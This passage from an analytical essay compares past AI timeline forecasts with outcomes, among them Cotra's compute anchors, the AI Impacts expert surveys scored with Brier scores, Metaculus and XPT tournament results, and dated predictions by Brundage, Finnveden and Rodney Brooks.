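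The reply also disputed Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift had occurred. The critic thought reasoning models were just the kind of change Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander had mentioned them, but considered the change too small to matter in a forecasting model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. The evidence about efficiency favors Alexander, because the tenfold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning equals only about a year of growth at recent rates.

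The critic wrote that Cotra had been wrong and Yudkowsky right, and Alexander called a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. Both sides relied on newer forecasts, which put human-level AI in the late 2020s to the 2040s. Transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet judge the accuracy of Cotra's 2050 median. An arrival in 2030 would count heavily against her forecast but would not refute the model by itself, since she gave that an 8% chance.

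### What the record implies about the anchors

In the *Two-year update*, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, mostly for reasons unrelated to the three trends. Part of the change came from a new definition of the target. She had come to think that AI would transform the world once it could automate most AI research, which is easier than automating nearly all remote work. She also gave more weight to short horizons, because a model that writes code needn't be able to learn entirely new skills efficiently.

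Cotra's forecast was based on the assumption that training data should grow with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that it should grow in direct proportion. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, because her method fixes the model's size at that of a brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Commenters objected that discovering a more efficient way to train good models could hardly make AI more distant. This is a weakness in the method, because if a smaller model trained on more data can do the same work, the brain's size is a poor guide to the size of model needed.

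The lifetime anchor, the lowest, can be tested roughly. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since GPT-3, GPT-6 Astra's training compute is equivalent to about 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, or 100 times the anchor's median. GPT-6 Astra is not transformative AI, so by the argument Cotra applied to AlphaStar, the anchor now deserves even less than the 5% weight she originally gave it.

Alexander goes further and says that the short-horizon anchor has been ruled out. He relies on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. By early 2026 models could do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a full day, yet they were not transformative. But Cotra's horizon is the length of a training example, while METR measures the length of a completed task. A model trained mainly to predict the next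 word that can do hours of useful work is evidence for short horizons, because developers may not need training examples as long as the work itself.

No one has yet trained a model with the compute that the short-horizon anchor requires. Its median is 10³¹ FLOP, about ten times GPT-6 Astra's total in 2020 terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers will reach that median in late 2027. The same test will then apply to this anchor, which has four times the weight of the lifetime anchor.

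## Surveys of AI researchers

Cotra stated an assumption at every step of her model, so critics could challenge each one. Survey organizers instead ask researchers for a date, and the researchers weigh hardware, algorithms and everything else in their heads. Surveys are quick and can cover tasks nobody has modeled, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller. But outsiders can't inspect the reasoning, so they have to judge a survey by how accurate its forecasts turn out to be.

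### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known survey of the decade, run in May and June 2016. The team invited 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They offered a payment, kept the questionnaire to 12 minutes, and left the topic out of the invitation to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views. Of those invited, 352 (21%) responded. Non-respondents had more citations on average (about 4,500 against 2,700) and slightly longer careers, but neither trait predicted a researcher's forecasts.

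The main question was when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The organizers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Researchers with first degrees from Asia put the 50% date 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North America put it 74 years away.

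The survey's forecasts that can now be checked are for 32 narrower tasks, from winning at poker to proving publishable theorems. Each researcher received four tasks at random, so 24 to 52 people judged each one.

### Two forms of the same question

The organizers asked half of the researchers in how many years a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Both forms pick out points on the same curve, so the two groups should have given matching answers. Often they did not, as the medians that AI Impacts published show:

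| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 40 | 30% in 40 years |
| Automating the job of AI researcher | 50 | 10% in 50 years |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | 10 | 27.5% in 10 years |
| A high-school history essay with high marks | 7 | 25% in 10 years |
| Simple Python programs | 10 | 50% in 10 years |

For 28 of the 32 tasks, the first group's median date for a 50% chance was at most ten years away. The second group gave only 16 tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years. The gap does not appear for every task, as the Python row shows. The first group put the 50% date at exactly ten years for 15 tasks. The second group's ten-year chance was below 50% for seven of these, exactly 50% for five, and above 50% for three.

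Grace and her co-organizers found no clear evidence about which form of the question produces better forecasts, so the headline date of 2061 is an average of the forecasts from two groups who disagreed.

The organizers found an even larger gap when they asked about jobs instead of tasks. Some researchers estimated when four occupations would be automated, then the occupation they expected to go last, and finally all occupations. Their average forecast reached a 50% chance of all occupations being automated after 122 years, compared with 45 years for every task, even though a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can presumably do every job.

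The gap between task and job forecasts has persisted in later surveys, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, could not explain it. They suggest that thinking through particular jobs may change people's expectations, or that people imagine the jobs actually disappearing, although the question is only about whether automation is feasible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the task and job answers from the 2023 survey and took medians instead of averages. This gave a 50% date of 2073, compared with the published date of 2047 for tasks alone. He also found that people quote the earlier task date far more often than the job date.

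### Earlier and later polls

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. The survey defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier target than some other surveys used.

Their sample was also unusual. Walsh (2017) notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field that aims to build general-purpose AI, and this group was the most likely to reply. The later date in the 2016 survey is therefore weak evidence that experts had become more pessimistic.

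Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, led a follow-up in late 2019, described in *Forecasting AI Progress*. Her team asked when tasks would be "achieved and made public", which outsiders can check, instead of when they would be "feasible". AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey almost unchanged in 2022 (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*) and ran it again in 2023, surveying researchers who had published in six venues instead of two.

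| Poll | Answers to the main question | Target | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | up to 170 | Most professions, at the level of a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 survey | 259 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 follow-up | 289 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 repeat | 461 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
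| 2023 repeat | 1,714 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

Zhang and her colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076 over three years of rapid progress in language models. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

They also averaged the answers differently, taking the median of the curves' parameters instead of the mean of the curves. In the 2016 data, this moved the date for high-level machine intelligence only from 2061 to 2058, but it made a large difference to some tasks. For outperforming professional testers at every Atari video game, the 2016 paper gave a 50% date 8.8 years away, in 2025, while the new method gives late 2033 from the same answers.

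### Scoring the first five and a half years

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (Levermore, February 2023) was the first full check of the 32 tasks. Levermore tested the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey and allowed one more year for a leading lab to do the work. He judged that 10 tasks had been done and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9.

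His Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.19 in this version and 0.21 in another version that he posted. The list of verdicts in the second version reproduces 0.21. Under his rounding rule, 24 tasks had a forecast of 10%, seven had 50% and one had 90%:

- 7 tasks at 50%, whatever the outcome: 7 × 0.25 = 1.75
- 1 task at 90%, done: 0.01
- 6 tasks at 10%, done: 6 × 0.81 = 4.86
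- 18 tasks at 10%, not done: 18 × 0.01 = 0.18

The total is 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives 0.21. The six surprises in the third line account for over 70% of the total. If Levermore had judged just one of them not done, the score would have been 0.19, which may be why the two versions differ.

Some of his other verdicts are also open to dispute. He counted the Atari task as not done, but Zhang and her colleagues counted it as done in March 2020, when DeepMind published a program called Agent57. Accepting their verdict would raise the score from 0.21 to 0.24. Their own tally suggests the surveyed researchers were slightly too optimistic, whereas his suggests they were slightly too cautious. The forecasts implied that 3.9 of the tasks Zhang's team was tracking would be completed by January 2022, and the team counted two, Atari and poker. The team noted, however, that nobody had tested recent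 language models on several of the others, so the difference between the tallies depends on who judges the language tasks.

Levermore then rescored the forecasts with every date 1.5 times further away or 1.5 times closer. The score worsened to between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the version. He took this as modest evidence that the researchers had judged the overall pace about right.

That conclusion depends heavily on his rounding rule. He thought that rounding down to the nearest stated probability unfairly penalized the researchers. We can check by drawing straight lines between the stated points, as in the Python example earlier, and scoring all 32 tasks again with the same verdicts:

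| Dates used | Levermore's rounding | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 0.19–0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 times further away | 0.26–0.27 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 times closer | 0.26–0.29 | 0.25 |

Rounding did not worsen the researchers' overall score. It lowered their forecasts for tasks that AI went on to do, which hurt the score, but also for tasks that AI failed to do, which helped. However, it made the alternative forecasts look much worse. With straight lines instead of rounding, forecasts that are 50% too slow score almost as well as the researchers' own, so the check gives little evidence about whether the researchers had the right pace.

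The straight-line forecasts add up to about 9.2 expected successes, which confirms Levermore's estimate of 9. But someone who spread those 9.2 evenly, giving every task a 29% chance, would also have scored 0.22. The researchers predicted roughly how many tasks AI would do, but their opinions about which ones barely improved their score. Levermore concluded that they did have some idea of which areas would advance fastest, because randomly reassigning the dates among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But he tried only one random assignment, and the average over all possible assignments is 0.27.

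The errors follow a clear pattern. Levermore judged that text and code had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Four tasks with at least a 50% chance had not happened:

- beating the best StarCraft players
- beating the best Angry Birds players
- beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice
- folding laundry

All four are games or physical work. Of the six that happened despite a 10% forecast, five involved language, code or speech. The sixth was generating video of a scene from a new angle.

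### The ten-year questions

The ten-year questions came due in June 2026. They allow a cleaner check than Levermore's because half of the researchers gave a probability for that exact date, so no rounding is needed. The verdicts in this table are new, not Levermore's. The second column shows the year the first group gave for a 50% chance, and the third shows the second group's probability for mid-2026.

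| Task | 50% date | Chance by 2026 | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outperform professional testers on all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Done | Agent57, March 2020 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 50% | Done | Levermore's verdict, February 2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay with high marks | 2023 | 25% | Done | GPT-4's exam results, March 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 5% | Done | 118 points out of 120, November 2025 |
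| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 30% | Done, judging by pace | Beijing half-marathon, April 2026 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 5% | Done, except perhaps for choosing the theorems | Results of October and November 2026 |
| Beat the best StarCraft players from video | 2021 | 70% | Not shown | Top 0.15% of players, 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | late 2021 | 55% | Not shown | Slow folding, November 2025 |

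The Putnam competition is a math exam for undergraduates in North America, and most of them can't solve its problems. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The exam had been public for almost a year, so its problems could have been in the training data, but the margin is large. The first group had estimated a 50% chance that AI would reach this milestone within 35 years of the survey, and it took less than ten.

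The forecast for research mathematics was further off. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that an internal model had found the core algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Both results came a few months after June 2026, but within the year that the survey's definition of "feasible" allows. It is still unclear whether they fit the survey's wording, because the task included "generating the theorems to prove" and people had posed both questions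 long before.

Researchers who had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 made almost the same mistake. In the 2023 survey, they put publishable theorems 22 years away and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in 2050. The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem, and its proof took three years. (The question also required the AI to work without further human input.)

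Experts disagreed widely even in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%, about a year before AI solved one.

Reuters reported in April 2026 that a humanoid robot built by the phone maker Honor had run a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace, 5 km takes about 12 minutes, which is faster than any person has run the distance on a road. The robots and people ran in separate lanes, so this was not quite the race the survey described.

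The researchers had thought laundry one of the easier tasks, but it turned out to be harder. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence showed a robot folding 50 unfamiliar garments in a home it had never been in. The company's tests allowed the robot more than three minutes for a T-shirt, far longer than a shop employee needs. Robots have improved quickly, so this verdict is the least certain in the table.

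Whether the StarCraft forecast was correct depends on what "feasible" means. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.85% of players on the European server in 2019 but did not beat the very best, though a well-funded lab might do so within a year if it tried. Zhang's team raised the same doubt about Angry Birds, a contest that mostly attracts academic groups with little computing power.

These eight tasks are not a fair sample, because they include the biggest surprises. Combining the new verdicts on them with Levermore's verdicts on the other 24 gives 15 tasks done and a rough Brier score of 0.29 for the whole list, worse than answering 50% to everything. If the theorem task counts as not done, the score is 0.26. The poor score comes mostly from the two mathematics tasks, and without them it is 0.25. These figures are provisional, because some tasks that Levermore judged not feasible in 2023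 have probably become feasible since. Translation and reading aloud are two examples, but changing their verdicts would not affect the score, because the researchers had given each of them 50%.

The probabilities that the second group gave for 2026 add up to about 13 tasks, and the first group's dates, interpolated linearly, imply about 18. AI has done at least 14 or 15, and a stricter recount of the remaining tasks could only raise that number. Neither question form has been clearly more accurate. Averaging the two, as the organizers did in 2016, gives about 16.

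### From tasks to high-level machine intelligence

Levermore suggested that his result should make people trust the researchers' long-range dates slightly more, but warned that accuracy on near-term tasks might not carry over to them. Several kinds of evidence suggest that it does not.

Zhang and her colleagues found no significant correlation between when their respondents expected AI to perform particular tasks and when they expected human-level machine intelligence. If researchers derived their long-range dates from their expectations about tasks, the two should be correlated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well, and the small advantage of those who expected it later was not statistically significant.

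The repeat surveys show the same disconnection over time:

| Survey | 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance | 50% chance of automating all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, AI completed many of the tasks on the list, several of them well ahead of forecast, but the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved only one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, that date moved 13 years earlier, and the date for automating all jobs moved 48 years earlier. The dates for the 32 individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues note that the 2023 survey followed the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Respondents probably changed their general impression of AI without rethinking the tasks one by one.

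Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. The forecast implied a 90% chance of that outcome, so the outcome is little evidence for or against the forecast's accuracy.

The order of the dates is also inconsistent. In 2016 the first group put publishable theorems 50 years away, ten years after high-level machine intelligence, even though a machine that can do every task must be able to prove theorems. In 2023 the forecast for solving a long-standing mathematical problem was 2050, three years after the forecast for every task. The researchers evidently regarded advanced mathematics as one of the last things that AI would master. It came decades earlier than they forecast, but in late 2025 robots were still slow at laundry, which the researchers had expected by about 2021.

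Correcting the long-range date for the mathematics error would make it decades earlier, while correcting it for the laundry error would make it later. One reason to give the laundry error more weight is that high-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on whichever task comes last. Early success on many tasks is weak evidence of when that will be.

Physical work may be the last to be automated. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected a robot to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home by about 2040, 17 years later. Forecasts like this bear more directly on when machines will be able to do every task than correct forecasts about language do, but they are much further from being checked.

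## Forecasting tournaments and individuals' dated predictions

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey spent about 12 minutes on it and were not rewarded for accuracy. In a forecasting tournament, people can revise their forecasts as news comes in, and the organizers score them and often pay the most accurate. A few individuals have also published dated predictions about AI and later graded themselves in public. Both records are small, but they cover what AI would be able to do in tests and how widely people would use it.

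### The questions on Metaculus

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money. They looked between six months and more than six years ahead, and they were of four kinds:

- scores on benchmarks
- computing, such as the FLOP/s per dollar of the best graphics card or the combined speed of the TOP500 supercomputers
- the number of papers that researchers would post in a given branch of machine learning
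- economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies

By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved, and Javier Prieto analyzed them for Open Philanthropy (2023). Each forecast was a probability distribution over possible values. Prieto calculated the percentile of each distribution at which the true value fell, with higher percentiles meaning faster progress. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

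Across all 69 questions they did, but the results differed among the four kinds of question. Progress on benchmarks was faster than the forecasters expected, while computing and paper counts grew more slowly. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than expected, but chance could explain the difference.

Prieto raised the idea that AI improved quickly on tests while its effects on the world lagged behind, but he also gave reasons to doubt it. Supercomputers on the TOP500 list mostly run scientific simulations, so their speed is a poor measure of AI progress. Paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines. In the comments on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a forum version of the analysis, he added that the worst computing misses came from a temporary jump in graphics-card prices, which he attributed to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency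 miners. The economic questions don't measure the use of AI, since a company's market value mostly reflects what investors expect.

The benchmark result is more reliable. Prieto was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters really had underestimated progress on benchmarks up to then, but he expected them to learn from it.

### What the log score showed

For a numerical question, Metaculus's log score compares the probability a forecaster placed at the true value with what a flat forecast over the allowed range would have placed there. In base 2, a score of zero means the forecast did as well as the flat one, each additional point means twice as much probability at the true value, and a negative score means the forecast did worse.

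For one question, forecasters predicted the best score that would be reached on COCO, an object-detection benchmark, by June 2021. Their median estimate was 57.36, and they put half of their probability between 57.32 and 57.61. The actual best score was 58.7, so their median was only about 2% too low. But their range was so narrow that their log score was −2.61, which means they gave the true value about a sixth of the probability that a flat forecast would have.

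| Questions about quantities | Average log score | Probability at the true value, compared with a flat forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned | 0.70 | 1.6 times |
| Smaller AI series, 2019–2020 | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| All of Metaculus | 2.17 | 4.5 times |

Prieto concluded that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance in the tournament, despite the prizes. Peter Mühlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, objected that many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before anyone knew the answer, which is unusual on the site. The comparison was therefore between long-range forecasts and mostly short-range ones.

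Prieto had checked whether tournament scores fell as the time between closing and resolution grew, and found no trend. But his 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.002 points per day to an equal gain. At the low end, a year's wait would lower scores by 0.73 points, half the gap between the tournament and the rest of the site. So his check doesn't answer Mühlbacher's objection.

Questions with a wide allowed range also give everyone a higher score, because a flat forecast over a very wide range is easy to beat. For the same reason, Prieto's finding that about 70% of the forecasts beat a flat one is hard to interpret. Mühlbacher gave the example of someone who assigns the correct probabilities to the sum of two fair dice. This person gives 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 less probability than a flat forecast does, and one of these comes up a third of the time, so they beat the flat forecast only two times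 in three.

The smaller series ran on a separate part of the site in late 2019 and early 2020. Its forecasters were a mix of Metaculus's best and AI safety experts. Their higher score may reflect skill, easier questions, or both, and only 11 of the resolved questions concerned quantities. On the 23 yes-or-no questions, they were if anything underconfident. Taken literally, Prieto's estimate means that events they called 70% likely happened about 85% of the time, although the interval around it just includes perfect calibration.

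### Whether Metaculus did better than chance

Another analysis judged Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions to be near chance, based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a small subset. Lower scores are better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus then published an analysis of all 152 AI questions that had resolved. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the community's median forecast scored 0.207. Metaculus's own aggregate, which gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

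Metaculus pointed out that even good forecasters get poor scores on uncertain questions. If an event has a 40% chance, a forecaster who says 40% can expect a score of 0.24. In a simulation that assumed the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, the community scored worse than its actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' calibration but weaker evidence that they knew much, because their forecasts removed only 17% of the error that always forecasting 50% would have produced.

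Metaculus scored the 88 questions about quantities with a measure that gives credit for coming close. The community's error was 0.096, 44% lower than the 0.172 for a flat forecast. Prieto used a log score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the true value. Forecasts like the one for COCO do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. The two analyses are therefore compatible if the forecasters were often close but overconfident, and Mühlbacher confirmed that overconfidence explained the worst results.

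Earlier reviews had not found that forecasts erred consistently in one direction. *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (July 2021) looked at 16 questions about quantities that bore on the speed of AI progress. Eight had resolved faster than predicted, or in a less safe direction, and eight had not. *How good were our AI timeline predictions so far?* (Hobbhahn, 2022) found decent accuracy and calibration on 22 questions. Those questions date from the winter of 2020–2021 and are sorted into the same four categories that Prieto used, so Hobbhahn's sample probably overlaps with Prieto's.

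### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who worked in teams and wrote down their reasons. Their spending forecasts proved far too low when put into Cotra's model. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that some teams argued for later dates for advanced AI because they thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Prieto's analysis a few months later suggested the opposite for benchmarks.

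The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, reported that 38 of the 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Those 38 covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but that AI surprised both groups. On the AI benchmark questions, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and AI experts 24.6%. One of those outcomes was an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

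Two groups of forecasters, recruited in different ways, both underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. The second tournament's benchmark forecasts resolved after ChatGPT's release, so the underestimation did not end in 2023.

### One forecaster's year

Miles Brundage marked 11 of his forecasts for 2017 true or false, and the wrong ones all overestimated AI. He published a Brier score of 0.22, but his calculation includes a twelfth forecast that he had meant to leave out, and without it the score is 0.21. Brundage noted that some of his forecasts could be wrong only by overestimating AI. For example, he predicted that AI would score more than 120% of a professional tester's result on certain games, with no upper limit, so faster progress could not have proved him wrong.

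His accuracy depended heavily on his method. For a set of about 57 Atari games, he plotted the best median score over time, where 100% is the level of a professional game tester. Extending the curve by eye, he put an 80% probability on a score between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017, and 60% on a score between 400% and 500%. The best program, Ape-X, reached 434%. He also put 60% on an average score between 1,500% and 4,000%, which was correct too. The average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, is 0.12 for these three forecasts and about 0.25 for the other eight, which is no better than answering 50% every time. The first two forecasts overlap, so they are barely separate successes.

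The forecasts left out how much computation the Atari successes would take. Ape-X used much more than earlier programs, and Marc Bellemare, a specialist whom Brundage consulted, told him that the score partly measured the resources available to researchers. Among programs that used about as much computation as those of 2016, the best median score was 223%, well below the predicted range.

Brundage traced his worst errors to trusting a few optimistic experts, on speech recognition and on the hard exploration game Montezuma's Revenge, and to assuming that popular research topics would soon yield results. In speech recognition, he had defined success as beating people on most recognized benchmarks. Although researchers had claimed better-than-human results on some further benchmarks by the time he graded himself, he marked the forecast false because programs still struggled with noise, accents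 and several people talking at once.

He gave a 50% chance that an AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and that forecast was still unresolved when he wrote. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one in private matches in December 2018, and the company announced the result in January 2019.

### When computers would win at Go

Go was the best-known case of an AI ability arriving sooner than people expected. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Some earlier predictions:

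| Forecaster | Year | Time until a computer would beat the best players | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, astrophysicist | 1997 | Perhaps a hundred years or more | Over 80 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, a designer of the chess computer Deep Blue | 2007 | Within 10 years | None |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | Maybe 10 years | About 8 years too late |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | About 10 years, at the current rate | About 8 years too late |

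Hsu predicted the date correctly but not the method. He expected faster chips to win at Go by searching enormous numbers of positions, as Deep Blue had in chess. AlphaGo also searched, but it used neural networks to select which moves to consider and to estimate who was ahead.

An extrapolation from 2013 results would have been more accurate than Bostrom's. That year Crazy Stone beat the former champion Yoshio Ishida with a four-stone head start, and Grace reported that programs were gaining about one stone a year. At that rate, a program would have played evenly with someone like Ishida in 2017 and with the world's best perhaps a year or two later, which is one to three years too late. But a forecaster had to pick the right starting point, and Bostrom used the same kind of trend and got 2024.

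### Extrapolating GPT-3's test scores

The most careful forecast of test performance from the period is by Lukas Finnveden, who asked in December 2020 how well larger versions of GPT-3 would do. OpenAI had published the scores of eight models of different sizes on dozens of language tests, in 11 categories such as translation, answering factual questions and arithmetic. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden worked in four steps:

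1. He rescaled each score so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant his estimate of the best possible result.
2. He related the scores to each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. He did not use model size directly, because OpenAI had trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens (word fragments), far more than the small ones needed. That made the small models look unusually good and would have hidden some of the benefit of size.
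3. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to the points. He preferred the S-curves, which flatten near the maximum, but thought they were more likely to underestimate progress than to overestimate it.
4. He used OpenAI's published formulas to convert a loss into the parameters and text needed to reach it. The training compute is then about 6 × parameters × tokens.

At 2020 prices, by his estimate, $1 billion would buy 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 760 times what GPT-3 had used. The results were:

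| Training compute compared with GPT-3 | Cost at 2020 prices | Finnveden's view of near-perfect scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | – | He would be somewhat surprised |
| 1,000 times | about $1 billion | The least it would take |
| 100,000 to 1 million times | $100 billion to $1 trillion | More likely than not |

He expected better software to cut the last figure to perhaps $10–100 billion, and cheaper hardware to cut it to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

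### How later models compared

Google's PaLM, a language model released in April 2022, gave the first check. It had 540 billion parameters and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens, so the formula puts its training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's. Finnveden added it to the old graph without refitting the curves. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* reports that its average score was right on the trend:

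- above trend: SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. PaLM also gained a lot on a test that its makers had designed to fool language models, though no more than an S-curve would suggest
- on trend: common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension
- below trend: filling in missing words, working out what a pronoun refers to, and factual questions

Finnveden did not treat the average as very meaningful, because it weights the categories arbitrarily. He also expected two years of better methods to put PaLM above a curve based on 2020 models, so he found a result on the trend slightly disappointing.

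By then DeepMind's Chinchilla results had shown that the formulas in step 4 gave too little training text for each model size. Developers could reach the same loss with less compute, so the 2020 graph overestimated the compute needed for high scores. One commenter estimated from the published charts that a result requiring 10²⁷ FLOP under the old formulas now needed only 10²⁵. Finnveden replied that loss was measured differently for the two sets of formulas, so they could not be compared so simply.

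In May 2023 he rebuilt the graph with the new formulas, fitted it to GPT-3 and PaLM, and added GPT-4. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's results on only four of the tests. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions, on it when predicting how everyday scenes continue, and below it on pronoun questions and reading questions that involve arithmetic. Its average was again on trend. This supports the method but does not test the 2020 forecast, because the curves had changed.

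Finnveden's 2020 forecast was too cautious about compute. GPT-4 used 67 times as much as GPT-3, and he had thought that even 100 times as much would probably not be enough. Yet GPT-4 scored close to the maximum on the science questions (96%) and the everyday scenes (95%), though its scores of 88% and 81% on the other two tests left clear room for improvement. If better methods made compute three times as effective each year after GPT-3, GPT-4's compute was equivalent to about 1,500 times GPT-3's in 2020 terms, just above his minimum and far below his best guess. GPT-4's final training run cost about $80 million at cloud prices, compared with his minimum of $1 billion at 2020 prices.

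In 2022, Finnveden noted the main limit of such checks. A test can't measure much more progress once models nearly solve it, and researchers had already moved to harder ones. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* later tested a similar method more formally. It fitted curves to the scores of all but the largest models, then compared the predictions with the largest models' actual scores. Overall scores on two of the harder tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, were fairly predictable from compute.

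Finnveden thought a model with near-perfect benchmark scores could easily be adapted to automate customer service, routine assistant work and some research chores, but companies might take years to do it. He did not expect such a model to automate most of the economy. He also warned that programs often solve benchmarks through statistical shortcuts, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a program reasons as people do.

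### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and spaceflight. He has reviewed them every January since. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few not before 2050. This table shows five of the predictions and their status in 2026.

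| Prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offered something like this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in five in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Language models, in 2023 |
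| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration, in Brooks's view |
| A conversational program with long-term memory of context | Demonstration not before 2023, in use in 2025 | Not yet, in Brooks's view |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, though many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more predictions early because he judged that the events could no longer happen in time, and left 19 open.

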